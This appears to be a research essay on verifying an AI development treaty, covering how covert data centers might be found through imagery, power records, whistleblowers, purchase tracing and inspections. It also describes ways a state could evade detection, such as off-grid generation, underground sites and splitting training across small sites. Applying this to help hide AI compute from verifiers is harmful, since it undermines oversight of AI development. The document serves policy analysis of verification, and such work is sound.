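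They also give no figure for false alarms, ordinary buildings that the classifier took for data centers. In a search of a whole country, false alarms matter at least as much as misses. Suppose a country has a million buildings large enough for a 10 MW cluster, and ten of them contain a hidden data center. Suppose also that the software flags 90 percent of the hidden data centers and 0.1 percent of the other buildings.

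| | Buildings | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden data centers | 10 | 9 |
| Other buildings | 999,990 | about 1,000 |

The software wrongly flags only one ordinary building in a thousand, but there are so many ordinary buildings that more than 99 percent of its alarms are false. No treaty is likely to allow a thousand challenge inspections on such weak evidence. Analysts would first have to check the flagged buildings in sharper images. If they dismissed 95 percent of the false alarms and kept eight of the nine real sites, about 58 buildings would remain, and roughly one in seven would be a hidden data center.

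A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent is also hard to achieve. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American survey in which 3 percent of commercial buildings with up to 18,500 square metres of floor space had a cooling tower. Software that flagged every such building with a tower would produce about 30,000 false alarms per million buildings. They argue that it would be unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres, about the size a 10 MW cluster needs, to have a whole array of towers beside it. This is plausible, but they have no count of such buildings.

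The search is much easier if it covers only new construction. If builders put up 10,000 buildings of the right size each year, the same software would produce about ten false alarms. States would therefore benefit from photographing each other's territory before a treaty takes effect, so they can later compare old and new images. Comparing images wouldn't help find a data center that was already running, or one in an old factory whose exterior had hardly changed.

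### Heat

A thermal camera can show whether equipment is warm, which helps correct estimates that count cooling units that are installed but not yet running. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50 MW building at the Vineland data center. The reported start date was October 2025 and cooling units already covered the roof, but every unit was cold, so the company concluded that the building was not yet operating. SynMax sells such surveys and so has an interest in presenting them as useful, but a uniformly cold roof is easy to interpret.

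A hostile state would keep drones out, so inspectors would have to rely on satellites, whose thermal images are coarser. The British company SatVu launched its second thermal satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026. Its images have 3.5-metre pixels, so a building 100 metres long would span about 29 of them, enough to distinguish a hot row of chillers from a cool roof. The Federation of American Scientists expects useful heat signatures to be visible at that resolution, though it lists the subject for future research.

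*Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that a satellite recorded heat from the largest cryptocurrency mine in the United States. The mine's location was already public, so the image shows that satellites can monitor a known site, but not that they can find a hidden one.

Searching by heat would also produce false alarms. According to DataCentreNews UK, SatVu plans to monitor steelworks, cement kilns and oil facilities too, and software searching for data centers could mistake their heat for a data center's. Temperature is a poor measure of power use, because cooling towers carry away much of a data center's heat as water vapour. Thermal images are therefore most useful for checking whether a suspect building is running, including at night. SatVu says a future group of satellites could photograph a site up to 20 times a day, which would make it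 much harder to switch the equipment off whenever a satellite passes.

### Electricity records

A data center's power use is also unusually steady. Koopmanschap and Barten say to look for a high, continuous load that differs little between day and night. For example, a shopping center might draw 10 MW in the afternoon and 2 MW at night, while a data center might draw 8 MW at both times.

The site's electricity company has the meter readings. It often knows about a large project before the first chip arrives, because the owner has to request a connection and may need a new substation. In Memphis, the utility had marked the substations for Colossus on a satellite image by July 2024. Grid operators, which manage the network across a region, also plan for large new customers. Epoch AI used announcements from one of them, MISO, to help find American data centers.

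Courts may limit what a government can make its own utilities disclose about private customers. Foreign inspectors would need a treaty right to see the utility's records and a way to check that the utility hadn't altered them.

Electricity meters measure actual use, while the cooling model estimates capacity. Epoch AI puts average use at 60 to 80 percent of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. A steady reading of 10 MW would suggest a site with a capacity of 12.5 to 17 MW. Inspectors who mistook use for capacity could underestimate how much computing a site can do.

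Many other customers also have flat loads, including smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, cold stores and telephone exchanges. Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest to tell apart from AI data centers, because they too are halls full of computers that run day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average. At a kilowatt per chip, they could power about 10 million H100-equivalents.

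Even so, electricity records can narrow a search far more than images can. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 MW. The true number is probably higher, and inspectors would also have to include the mines and factories. But a list of every customer in one country with large, steady electricity use would probably have hundreds or thousands of entries, not a million buildings. Most would be well-known businesses that an inspector could rule out with a phone call or a visit.

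Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining power records with images because a site hidden from one may still appear in the other. How much this helps depends on what causes the false alarms. If 1 percent of the 1,000 false alarms in the earlier example also had a large, steady power load, ten would remain. But if half of them were cryptocurrency mines, at least 500 would remain, because a mine can have both rows of fans and a steady load. Inspectors would have to visit the mines or find another way to check which chips they contained.

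### Generating power off the grid and building underground

A site that generates its own power doesn't appear in the utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a relatively easy way to avoid power monitoring at any scale. They add that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own generators could make this normal, so a site without a grid connection would no longer look suspicious.

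Generators can be detected in other ways, however. Residents of Memphis could count the turbines at Colossus in aerial photographs. A simple gas turbine turns about a third of its fuel's energy into electricity, so a 10 MW site would release about another 20 MW as heat at the turbines. It would also need a pipeline or regular fuel deliveries. But the turbines may not be next to the chips. 404 Media notes that xAI put turbines for Colossus 2 across the state border in Mississippi, so an analyst who looked only at the main building would have missed them.

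Building a data center underground would hide it and its cooling equipment from ordinary satellite images. It would still need power, fresh air and a way to release heat, and its builders would have to remove a great deal of rock or soil. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that seismic sensors could pick up vibrations from fans and compressors underground. The owner could dampen these vibrations, though, and the sensors have to be near the site, so inspectors could use them to check a suspected site but not to search a country.

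### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

China's 2021 crackdown on cryptocurrency mining is a rare test of how well a state can find hidden computing within its borders. The government controlled the police and the grid, and miners needed large amounts of electricity. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance tracked the result using the internet addresses of miners who connected to a sample of mining pools, which are services that combine miners' work. It estimated that China's share of Bitcoin mining fell from 44 percent in May 2021 to zero in July and August, then rose to 22 percent in September and was still 21 percent in January 2022.

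Miners could hardly have rebuilt a fifth of the world's capacity in a month. The Cambridge centre thought it more likely that many had kept mining through the summer and disguised their connections as foreign ones. Because miners can hide their location this way, all these percentages are uncertain.

The September figure corresponds to about 30 quintillion calculations per second. Mining machines of that period used roughly 30 to 100 joules per trillion calculations, depending on their age, so the machines in China would have drawn between 0.9 and 3 GW. Although mining was illegal there, that is as much power as 90 to 300 AI clusters of 10 MW each would draw.

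An AI project would be harder to hide than a mining operation of the same size. Unlike the linked chips in a training cluster, mining machines work almost independently of each other, so their owners can scatter them among many small buildings. The Cambridge centre named small, dispersed sites and off-grid power as the main ways miners avoided the ban. Local officials may also have tolerated some mines, so the surviving capacity may reflect weak enforcement as well as weak detection. The Cambridge figures can't separate the two, because they show how much mining continued, not how many sites the authorities looked for and missed.

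## Whistleblowers, spies, purchase records and how evidence is combined

The people who work in a large, well-guarded building know what it is for, which a satellite image may not show. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues describe three ways to learn from them: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. None needs new hardware, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that governments could have them ready within a year. But nobody can say in advance how well they will work, because that depends on how loyal or frightened a secret project's staff are.

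### Who would know, and who would tell

OpenAI named 287 contributors to its model GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues point out that these lists probably leave out builders, maintenance workers and suppliers. The officials who ordered an undeclared data center and the finance and legal staff who handled its contracts would know about it too.

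Someone can know about a data center without knowing that it is illegal. An electrician may have wired a hall for 10,000 chips without knowing that the government left the hall out of its declaration. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest letting employees read the parts of the declaration that concern their work, so they can tell an inspector if something is missing.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines why people blow the whistle. At least 87 percent of the 30 whistleblowers seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. Money was part of the motive in 27 percent of cases, although few whistleblowers could have claimed a reward. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. The cases come from lists of well-known whistleblowers, most of them in the United States, so they provide little evidence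 about people who stayed silent or who live in a police state.

Most of these whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it, but half first told someone inside their own organisation. Ongoing wrongdoing with a known end date typically lasted about three years, long enough for a secret AI project to finish several training runs.

Beri and Baker recommend paying whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of any penalty that results from their tip. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already does this and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010 (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). The same arrangement would work for companies that break domestic law. A state that breaks a treaty may never pay a fine, so the treaty's other members would probably have to fund the rewards.

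### Protection from one's own government

An employee who reports a secret state project can't ask the local police for protection. Encrypted messages may not keep the report secret, because the government could watch the employee by camera or tamper with their computer. Baker and colleagues propose that governments regularly send AI staff to a nearby office that foreign inspectors have secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the government couldn't tell who had reported something. Both sides would agree in advance on what inspectors may ask, to protect trade secrets. Scher suggests guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers who have to flee and to their families.

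A government is unlikely to send the staff of a project it denies having. Inspectors could check the attendance list against scientific publications and social media to see who was missing, and attendees could mention absent colleagues. But Baker and colleagues concede that the scheme might fail if a government divided the work carefully and chose loyal people.

### Interviews and spies

People may accidentally give a project away in an interview. If inspectors separately ask ten engineers what a building is for, all ten have to tell the same cover story and answer follow-up questions consistently. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a site. Polygraphs would add little, since scientists have not established that they work reliably for screening. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could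 abuse them.

Intelligence agencies can recruit sources and intercept messages. Baker and colleagues would leave this work to national agencies, which have decades of experience, because states would not want an international body spying on them. Countries without a strong agency would have to rely on those with one. Under a treaty between the United States and China, for example, each would have good reason to catch the other cheating. But an agency often can't show its evidence without exposing its source, so other governments may have to take an accusation on trust.

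*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but also flood agencies with disinformation, which would make human sources more valuable. It adds that security services could use AI to predict where foreign intelligence officers will operate, so those sources may become harder to meet.

### Following money and purchases

Banks look for money laundering by checking who their customers are and reporting transactions that make no sense for a particular customer. A single report rarely proves anything, but a government office that receives reports from many banks can connect them. Chip sellers, cloud companies and makers of cooling equipment could check their customers and report suspicious orders in the same way. If a furniture company ordered cooling for a 10 MW site, the supplier could ask why and report an unconvincing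 answer. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, two include financial intelligence and two others require cloud companies to check who their customers are.

At the H100's launch price, 10,000 chips would cost about $340 million. A private company would struggle to hide that spending from its auditors and banks, but a state could hide it in a defence budget. In that case, investigators would learn more from suppliers than from the state's accounts.

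C4ADS, a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, traced chip purchases through Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Its report, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, often within large orders for many products. One state institute bought four A100s for a "communications management platform" from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Unlike estimates of total smuggling, the contracts identify particular buyers. But 56 chips are a tiny fraction of the hundreds of thousands that smugglers probably moved in 2024 and 2025, and a covert project would not publish its contracts.

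Purchases reveal more when very few companies sell the product. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) recommends watching the few companies that make pressure vessels suitable for underwater data centers, and the ships that lay power cables. These ships broadcast their positions. Finding an underwater data center would be much harder once it was installed.

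### Watching where researchers work

Scher estimates that the researchers who matter to frontier AI probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. That is few enough that an intelligence agency might notice if a group of them changed jobs or stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Hardware security researchers, whom a state might need to defeat monitoring devices on chips, are fewer still. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 of them.

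Many researchers disappear from public view for ordinary reasons. Suppose there are 20,000 researchers and 5 percent of them retire, change careers or join a secretive company each year. That is 1,000 people, and a covert project that recruited 100 more would only raise the total to 1,100. Ten colleagues leaving the same laboratory in one month would be a better clue. Tracking researchers will also become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research, although people would still have to build and maintain the data center.

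### How likely is a leak?

A simple model shows why the size of a project matters. If each of N people has a chance p of revealing the secret in a given year, and they act independently, then:

chance of at least one leak in a year = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each staff member has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking in a given year, a project with 1,000 staff has a 63 percent chance of a leak that year. The chance is about 10 percent for a project with 100 staff and 25 percent for a team the size of GPT-4's.

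The 0.1 percent is only an illustration, and it may be much too high. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated p from three American secrets that came out: the mass surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA) that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests, and the Tuskegee study, in which health officials withheld penicillin from men with syphilis. The NSA case gave the lowest rate and the FBI case the highest.

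| Staff | Yearly leak chance if p is 0.1 percent | At the FBI rate (0.0245 percent) | At the NSA rate (0.0004 percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 percent | 2.4 percent | 0.04 percent |
| 1,000 | 63 percent | 22 percent | 0.4 percent |

Grimes's rates may be too low because he counted everyone who might have known, including all 30,000 NSA employees. They may also be too high for secrets in general, because all three secrets he studied eventually came out.

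The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because colleagues go through the same vetting, fear the same police and hear about the same arrests. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that discipline holds and p is only 0.01 percent, and a 10 percent chance that it has broken down and p is 0.91 percent. The average p is still 0.1 percent, but the chance of a leak among 1,000 staff falls from 63 percent to 19 percent. It falls because most leaks would come from projects where discipline has broken down, and other leaks would expose those projects anyway.

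A leak also has to reach someone who will act on it. Before Frederic Whitehurst exposed problems with the FBI's forensic tests, he wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors, who ignored them.

### Secret weapons programmes

Governments have kept much larger projects secret for years.

| Programme | Began | Came to light | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons, modern programme | 1973–74 | 1989 | A defector |
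| Iraqi biological weapons | By 1974 | 1995 | Unexplained purchases, then a defector |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | About 2000 | 2002 | An exiled opposition group |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | About 2006 | 2009 | Western intelligence agencies |

The Soviet programme is the hardest case for anyone who relies on leaks. Davis (1999) estimates in *Nuclear blindness* that Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian biotechnology organisation, employed at least 50,000 people at its height, and that the Defence Ministry's own sites had another 15,000. If each person had a 0.1 percent chance of talking in any year, about 65 would have talked every year. But about 15 years passed before Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute, defected in 1989. That is about one decisive leak per million person-years, a quarter of the lowest rate Grimes found. The comparison is rough, because the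 workforce was smaller at first and many employees may have known only fragments.

An earlier warning came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk. A Russian-language magazine reported the accident that November. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* recounts that the authorities blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth 13 years later. Davis also blames Western governments, which had closed intelligence desks and cut budgets after the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. A senior British official called the threat "nebulous" in 1979, even after the anthrax leak.

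UN inspectors learned from suppliers that Iraq had imported tonnes of bacterial growth medium, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq couldn't explain the purchases, and in July 1995 it admitted that it had made biological agents. It revealed much more after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected that August.

The two Iranian plants stayed secret for much less time, although Iran had been developing centrifuges covertly since the 1980s. Foreign agencies were watching Iran closely, which may explain much of the difference. Neither plant was enriching uranium when it was exposed, whereas a covert AI project might already have finished a training run. All four examples are programmes that were eventually exposed, so they probably understate how long such programmes stay secret.

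### How weak signs add up

Investigators will usually have several weak clues, which they can combine using Bayes' rule. Each clue has a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often it appears when there is a hidden data center than when there isn't.

final odds = prior odds × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio

Suppose inspectors think a warehouse has a 2 percent chance of hiding a data center, or odds of 1 to 49. They then learn that its owner bought a lot of cooling equipment. If 60 percent of owners of hidden data centers would make such a purchase, but only 10 percent of owners of ordinary warehouses would, the likelihood ratio is 6. The odds rise to 6 to 49, a probability of about 11 percent.

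Next, an anonymous caller claims that the building is full of computers. If 20 percent of hidden data centers would prompt such a call, but only 1 percent of ordinary warehouses, the ratio is 20. The odds become 120 to 49, a probability of 71 percent.

But suppose the caller is a clerk who has never been inside and guessed about the computers after seeing the cooling order. Even if the building were a cold store, such an order might prompt a call 10 percent of the time. The second ratio is then only 2, and the final odds are 12 to 49, or 20 percent. Inspectors who treated the two clues as independent would be far too confident.

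American intelligence agencies made a similar mistake before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They circulated about a hundred reports from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories. In the warehouse example, a satellite picture of the cooling units would add little to the purchase record, because both show the same equipment. Learning that a batch of missing chips was last recorded in the same town would be far more informative.

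### From suspicion to a challenge inspection

At 20 percent, inspectors would probably start by asking the owner for an explanation. This is the mildest response that Baker and colleagues suggest for ambiguous evidence. If the explanation left doubts, a tour of the cold store might resolve them. If it didn't, inspectors could interview more staff and demand more records than usual. In an extreme case, they could ask the state to switch off its declared AI clusters during the investigation, but this would be expensive and would not stop a hidden cluster.

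The last resort is a challenge inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request one anywhere in another member's territory, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. The state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. It must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them inside within 108. Meanwhile, they can check vehicles leaving the site. The state may cover sensitive equipment unrelated to the complaint.

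A similar procedure could work well for data centers. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fills 1,250 eight-chip servers, which would be hard to move past inspectors at the gate. The owner could much more quickly erase the records of what the chips had computed, so inspectors might confirm that a cluster existed without learning what it was for.

States may also limit the number of visits. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. In the earlier example of a satellite search, eight of the 58 remaining suspect buildings were hidden data centers. Three random visits would have a 36 percent chance of finding at least one, compared with 67 percent for seven. Inspectors could improve these odds by using tips and purchase records to decide where to go first.

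Some cheating may never produce enough evidence for a confident accusation. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before an agreement, it could gain 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous proof. With 50 million H100-equivalents in the world, that would be 50,000 to 700,000 of them. A commenter quotes this estimate under the group's post *additional research for plan a*, which says the team remains very uncertain about covert projects.

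### When a search finds nothing

How much a failed search proves depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a rival has a secret project with 100 staff, and five years pass without a leak. Even if p is 0.1 percent, a real project would have a 61 percent chance of going that long without a leak, so the government should lower its estimate only to 13 percent. At the FBI rate, the estimate should fall only to 18 percent. If the project needed 1,000 people and p really were 0.1 percent, the estimate should fall to 0.2 percent.

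Random inspections can provide stronger evidence, because inspectors can calculate their chance of finding a hidden site. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers a covert project spread over 130 small sites among about 235,000 possible hosts in the United States. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If they found nothing, an initial 20 percent suspicion that the project existed would fall to about 1 percent. But this assumes that inspectors always recognise a hidden site when they visit it. If the project used only 13 sites, the same inspections would have a 26 percent chance of finding one, and finding nothing would lower the suspicion only to about 16 percent.

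Repeating a search doesn't help much if it fails for the same reason each time. A satellite that can't detect an underground data center will miss it on every pass. A treaty's clean record is also limited evidence that its verification works. The strongest nuclear verification systems have no known major failures, but Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports at most a few known attempts to cheat them, and nobody can count the attempts that went unnoticed.

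An innocent state may find it just as hard to prove it has nothing to hide. Iraq said it had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991, along with the documents. In 1999, after years of UN inspections, Davis wrote that the inspectors still had no confidence that the programme had ended. American teams searched the country after the 2003 invasion and found no stockpiles of biological weapons.

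## How small a hidden project can be

A search may also find nothing because the project is small. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a search for hidden chips stops working below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, assuming the owner isn't trying to hide the site. Some proposed treaties would require inspectors to find much smaller projects, and technical progress keeps making small projects more capable.

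### What gives a site away at each size

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cost of chips | Likely cooling equipment | Buildings that look or draw power alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | $3.1 billion | Many cooling towers or large chillers | A few big factories and cryptocurrency mines |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | $310 million | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | Factories, mines, large campuses |
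| 1,000 | 1 MW | $31 million | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | $3.1 million | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Almost any mid-size business |

The power figures use a rounded value of 1 kilowatt per chip. The chip costs assume $500,000 for 16 H100s, the 2025 price in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

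Hidden projects become much harder to detect as they shrink from 10,000 chips to 1,000, because smaller data centers use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, so a 1 MW data center normally has air-cooled chillers, as many hospitals do. A cluster of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble the packaged air conditioners on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. Aerial photographs are sharper than satellite images but show the same ordinary equipment. Electricity records also become less useful, since a steady 100 kW is normal for a business with a lot of refrigeration.

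The figure of 10,000 could be wrong in either direction. It rests only on Clymer's test of satellite-image software. As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, one such test can show that sites of this size are detectable, but it can't rule out detecting smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods than the public knows about.

Concealment would make even larger sites hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They rate satellite images, aerial photographs and power records as somewhat useful for finding a concealed site of 100,000 chips, but not useful for finding one of 10,000. They studied concealment only briefly and describe this part of their analysis as very uncertain.

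### How much computing the proposals would ban

Four of the eight proposals reviewed set a compute threshold. The two most permissive are *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025).

| Proposal | Bans training above | Requires permission or monitoring above | Limit on computing speed or cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites |
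| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or about 5,000 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 50,000 H100s |

Koopmanschap and Barten list 10²⁵ as the threshold for a ban, but Al Ramiah and colleagues give it only as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny.

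To compare these limits with the size of a site, suppose each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. That is about 20 percent of its peak speed on 8-bit numbers, which is more cautious than the 35 percent assumed in earlier examples.

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second)

| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
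| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |

A developer would need about 290 chips to reach 10²⁴ FLOP within 100 days, 2,900 to reach 10²⁵ and 290,000 to reach 10²⁷. Inspectors would have a good chance of finding the largest project from its building and power use, but could easily miss the two smaller ones.

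Higher limits on training are easier to enforce, but they permit more. A ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP would still allow a model as large as Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Lowering the limit to 10²⁴ FLOP would prevent anyone from repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose the lower limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

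In *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of their paper, Koopmanschap and Barten write that a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. But the number of chips a run needs depends on how long its owner is willing to wait. In 100 days, 10,000 H100s can perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and in a year about 1.3 × 10²⁶. Only the two proposals with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP set it above both figures. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s could exceed even that limit within a year.

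An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s, the limit in the draft treaty, would need five years to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP, but only 18 days to reach 10²², the level at which a run requires approval. To enforce the cluster limit itself, inspectors would have to find sites much smaller than the 100-chip container.

### Better algorithms and data

Most training compute has traditionally gone into pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text or other data. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less pretraining compute. The best-known estimate, from 2024, is that the compute needed fell by about two-thirds each year between 2012 and 2023.

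More recent estimates are higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it measures how quickly the smallest amount of compute used to reach that level fell. The median rate was 16-fold a year, while an average weighted toward some capability levels was 60-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. It warns that some of the trend lines behind such estimates rest on only a handful of models, and that one implies an absurd 30,000-fold yearly gain.

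Even the lower estimates would quickly shrink the projects that inspectors have to find. Suppose that a dangerous training run takes 10,000 chips today:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3,300 | 1,100 | 370 |
| 10-fold | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 20-fold | 500 | 25 | 1 |

A fixed threshold would therefore permit more capable models every year. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel revise the threshold regularly and lower it when a model reaches a given performance level with less compute than before. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission update its thresholds without Parliament's full approval.

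But lowering the threshold makes violations harder to detect. If a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP fell threefold a year, it would reach 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the most that 10,000 H100s can do in 100 days, in about three years. If it fell tenfold a year, it would take about a year and a half. Under the draft treaty, a threefold fall each year would reduce the limit of 16 H100s to less than one H100 after three years. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better algorithms, since they doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

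More efficient training can make a hidden project much smaller. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the small AI company Magic, describes a model the company pretrained with 1.58 × 10²³ FLOP, for about $500,000. The model predicted unseen private code as well as the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which took 9.67 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 60 times as much. DeepSeek's training run would occupy 10,000 H100 chips for four weeks. Sixteen H100s could do the arithmetic for Magic's run in about nine and a half months, though their memory might be too small for the model.

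After brief further training on mathematics, Magic's model solved 31 percent of a set of private competition problems, compared with 65 percent for the finished DeepSeek model. Magic's next larger model solved 72 percent, but its pretraining took 1.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an amount the draft treaty would ban. Magic also concentrated on code and AI research at the expense of subjects such as local news, which would probably concern an inspector less. A hidden project could use Magic's methods only if it rediscovered or stole them.

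Progress may have sped up in 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that this loss has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast as before. Both better methods and more compute lower loss, so the faster fall doesn't show how much less compute a hidden project would need.

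### Do small projects gain as much?

Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient, but this extrapolates far beyond the experiments.

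Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured small-scale progress directly by training models with each year's public data and methods from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At that scale, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which is far below the estimates for large models.

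These results suggest that home computers will become dangerous more slowly than a tenfold yearly gain implies. They are less reassuring about hidden clusters, because a project with 1,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. That is 100,000 times the scale of Patel and Han's largest runs, and the transformer's advantage should be large at that scale.

### Better chips and training over several sites

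More efficient chips provide more computing for the same power. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, 10 MW of computing equipment could provide about 12,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 6,700 in an older cluster of H100s. If satellites can detect only sites above 10 MW, the amount of computing that a site can hide from them grows with each generation of chips, while the amount that a dangerous project needs keeps falling.

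An owner can also split a training run among several small sites. Normally the chips in a run share a building because they exchange data over links that carry hundreds of gigabits per second. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that AI development is harder to detect when training is distributed, using multiple clusters, or decentralised, with a community contributing its own machines.

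The best public evidence comes from decentralised projects. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters, or weights, on 500 billion tokens (short pieces of text). Over 40 days, volunteers connected 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, over the ordinary internet. The system split the model into seven stages, with one on each machine, and compressed the signals between stages about a hundredfold. Machines with the same stage occasionally averaged a small fraction of their weights in the background, so none had to stop and wait. For the same computing power, the system achieved 63 percent as much training as a conventional H100 cluster would have.

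A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 8.6 billion × 500 billion ≈ 2.6 × 10²² FLOP

That is above the level at which the draft treaty would require monitoring, yet 19 H100s could have done the same work in 40 days. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a much larger run, the biggest of its kind when the paper appeared in March. The run trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. This is almost half the draft treaty's limit, but only about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

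Spreading a project across many sites requires more chips and gives inspectors more chances to find it. At Agora's efficiency, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days would need about 4,600 H100s instead of 2,900, or 46 sites with 100 chips each. If inspectors had an independent 5 percent chance of finding each site, they would have a 91 percent chance of finding at least one. But a container with 100 chips is much harder to recognise than a building with 4,600, so the chance per site could be far below 5 percent.

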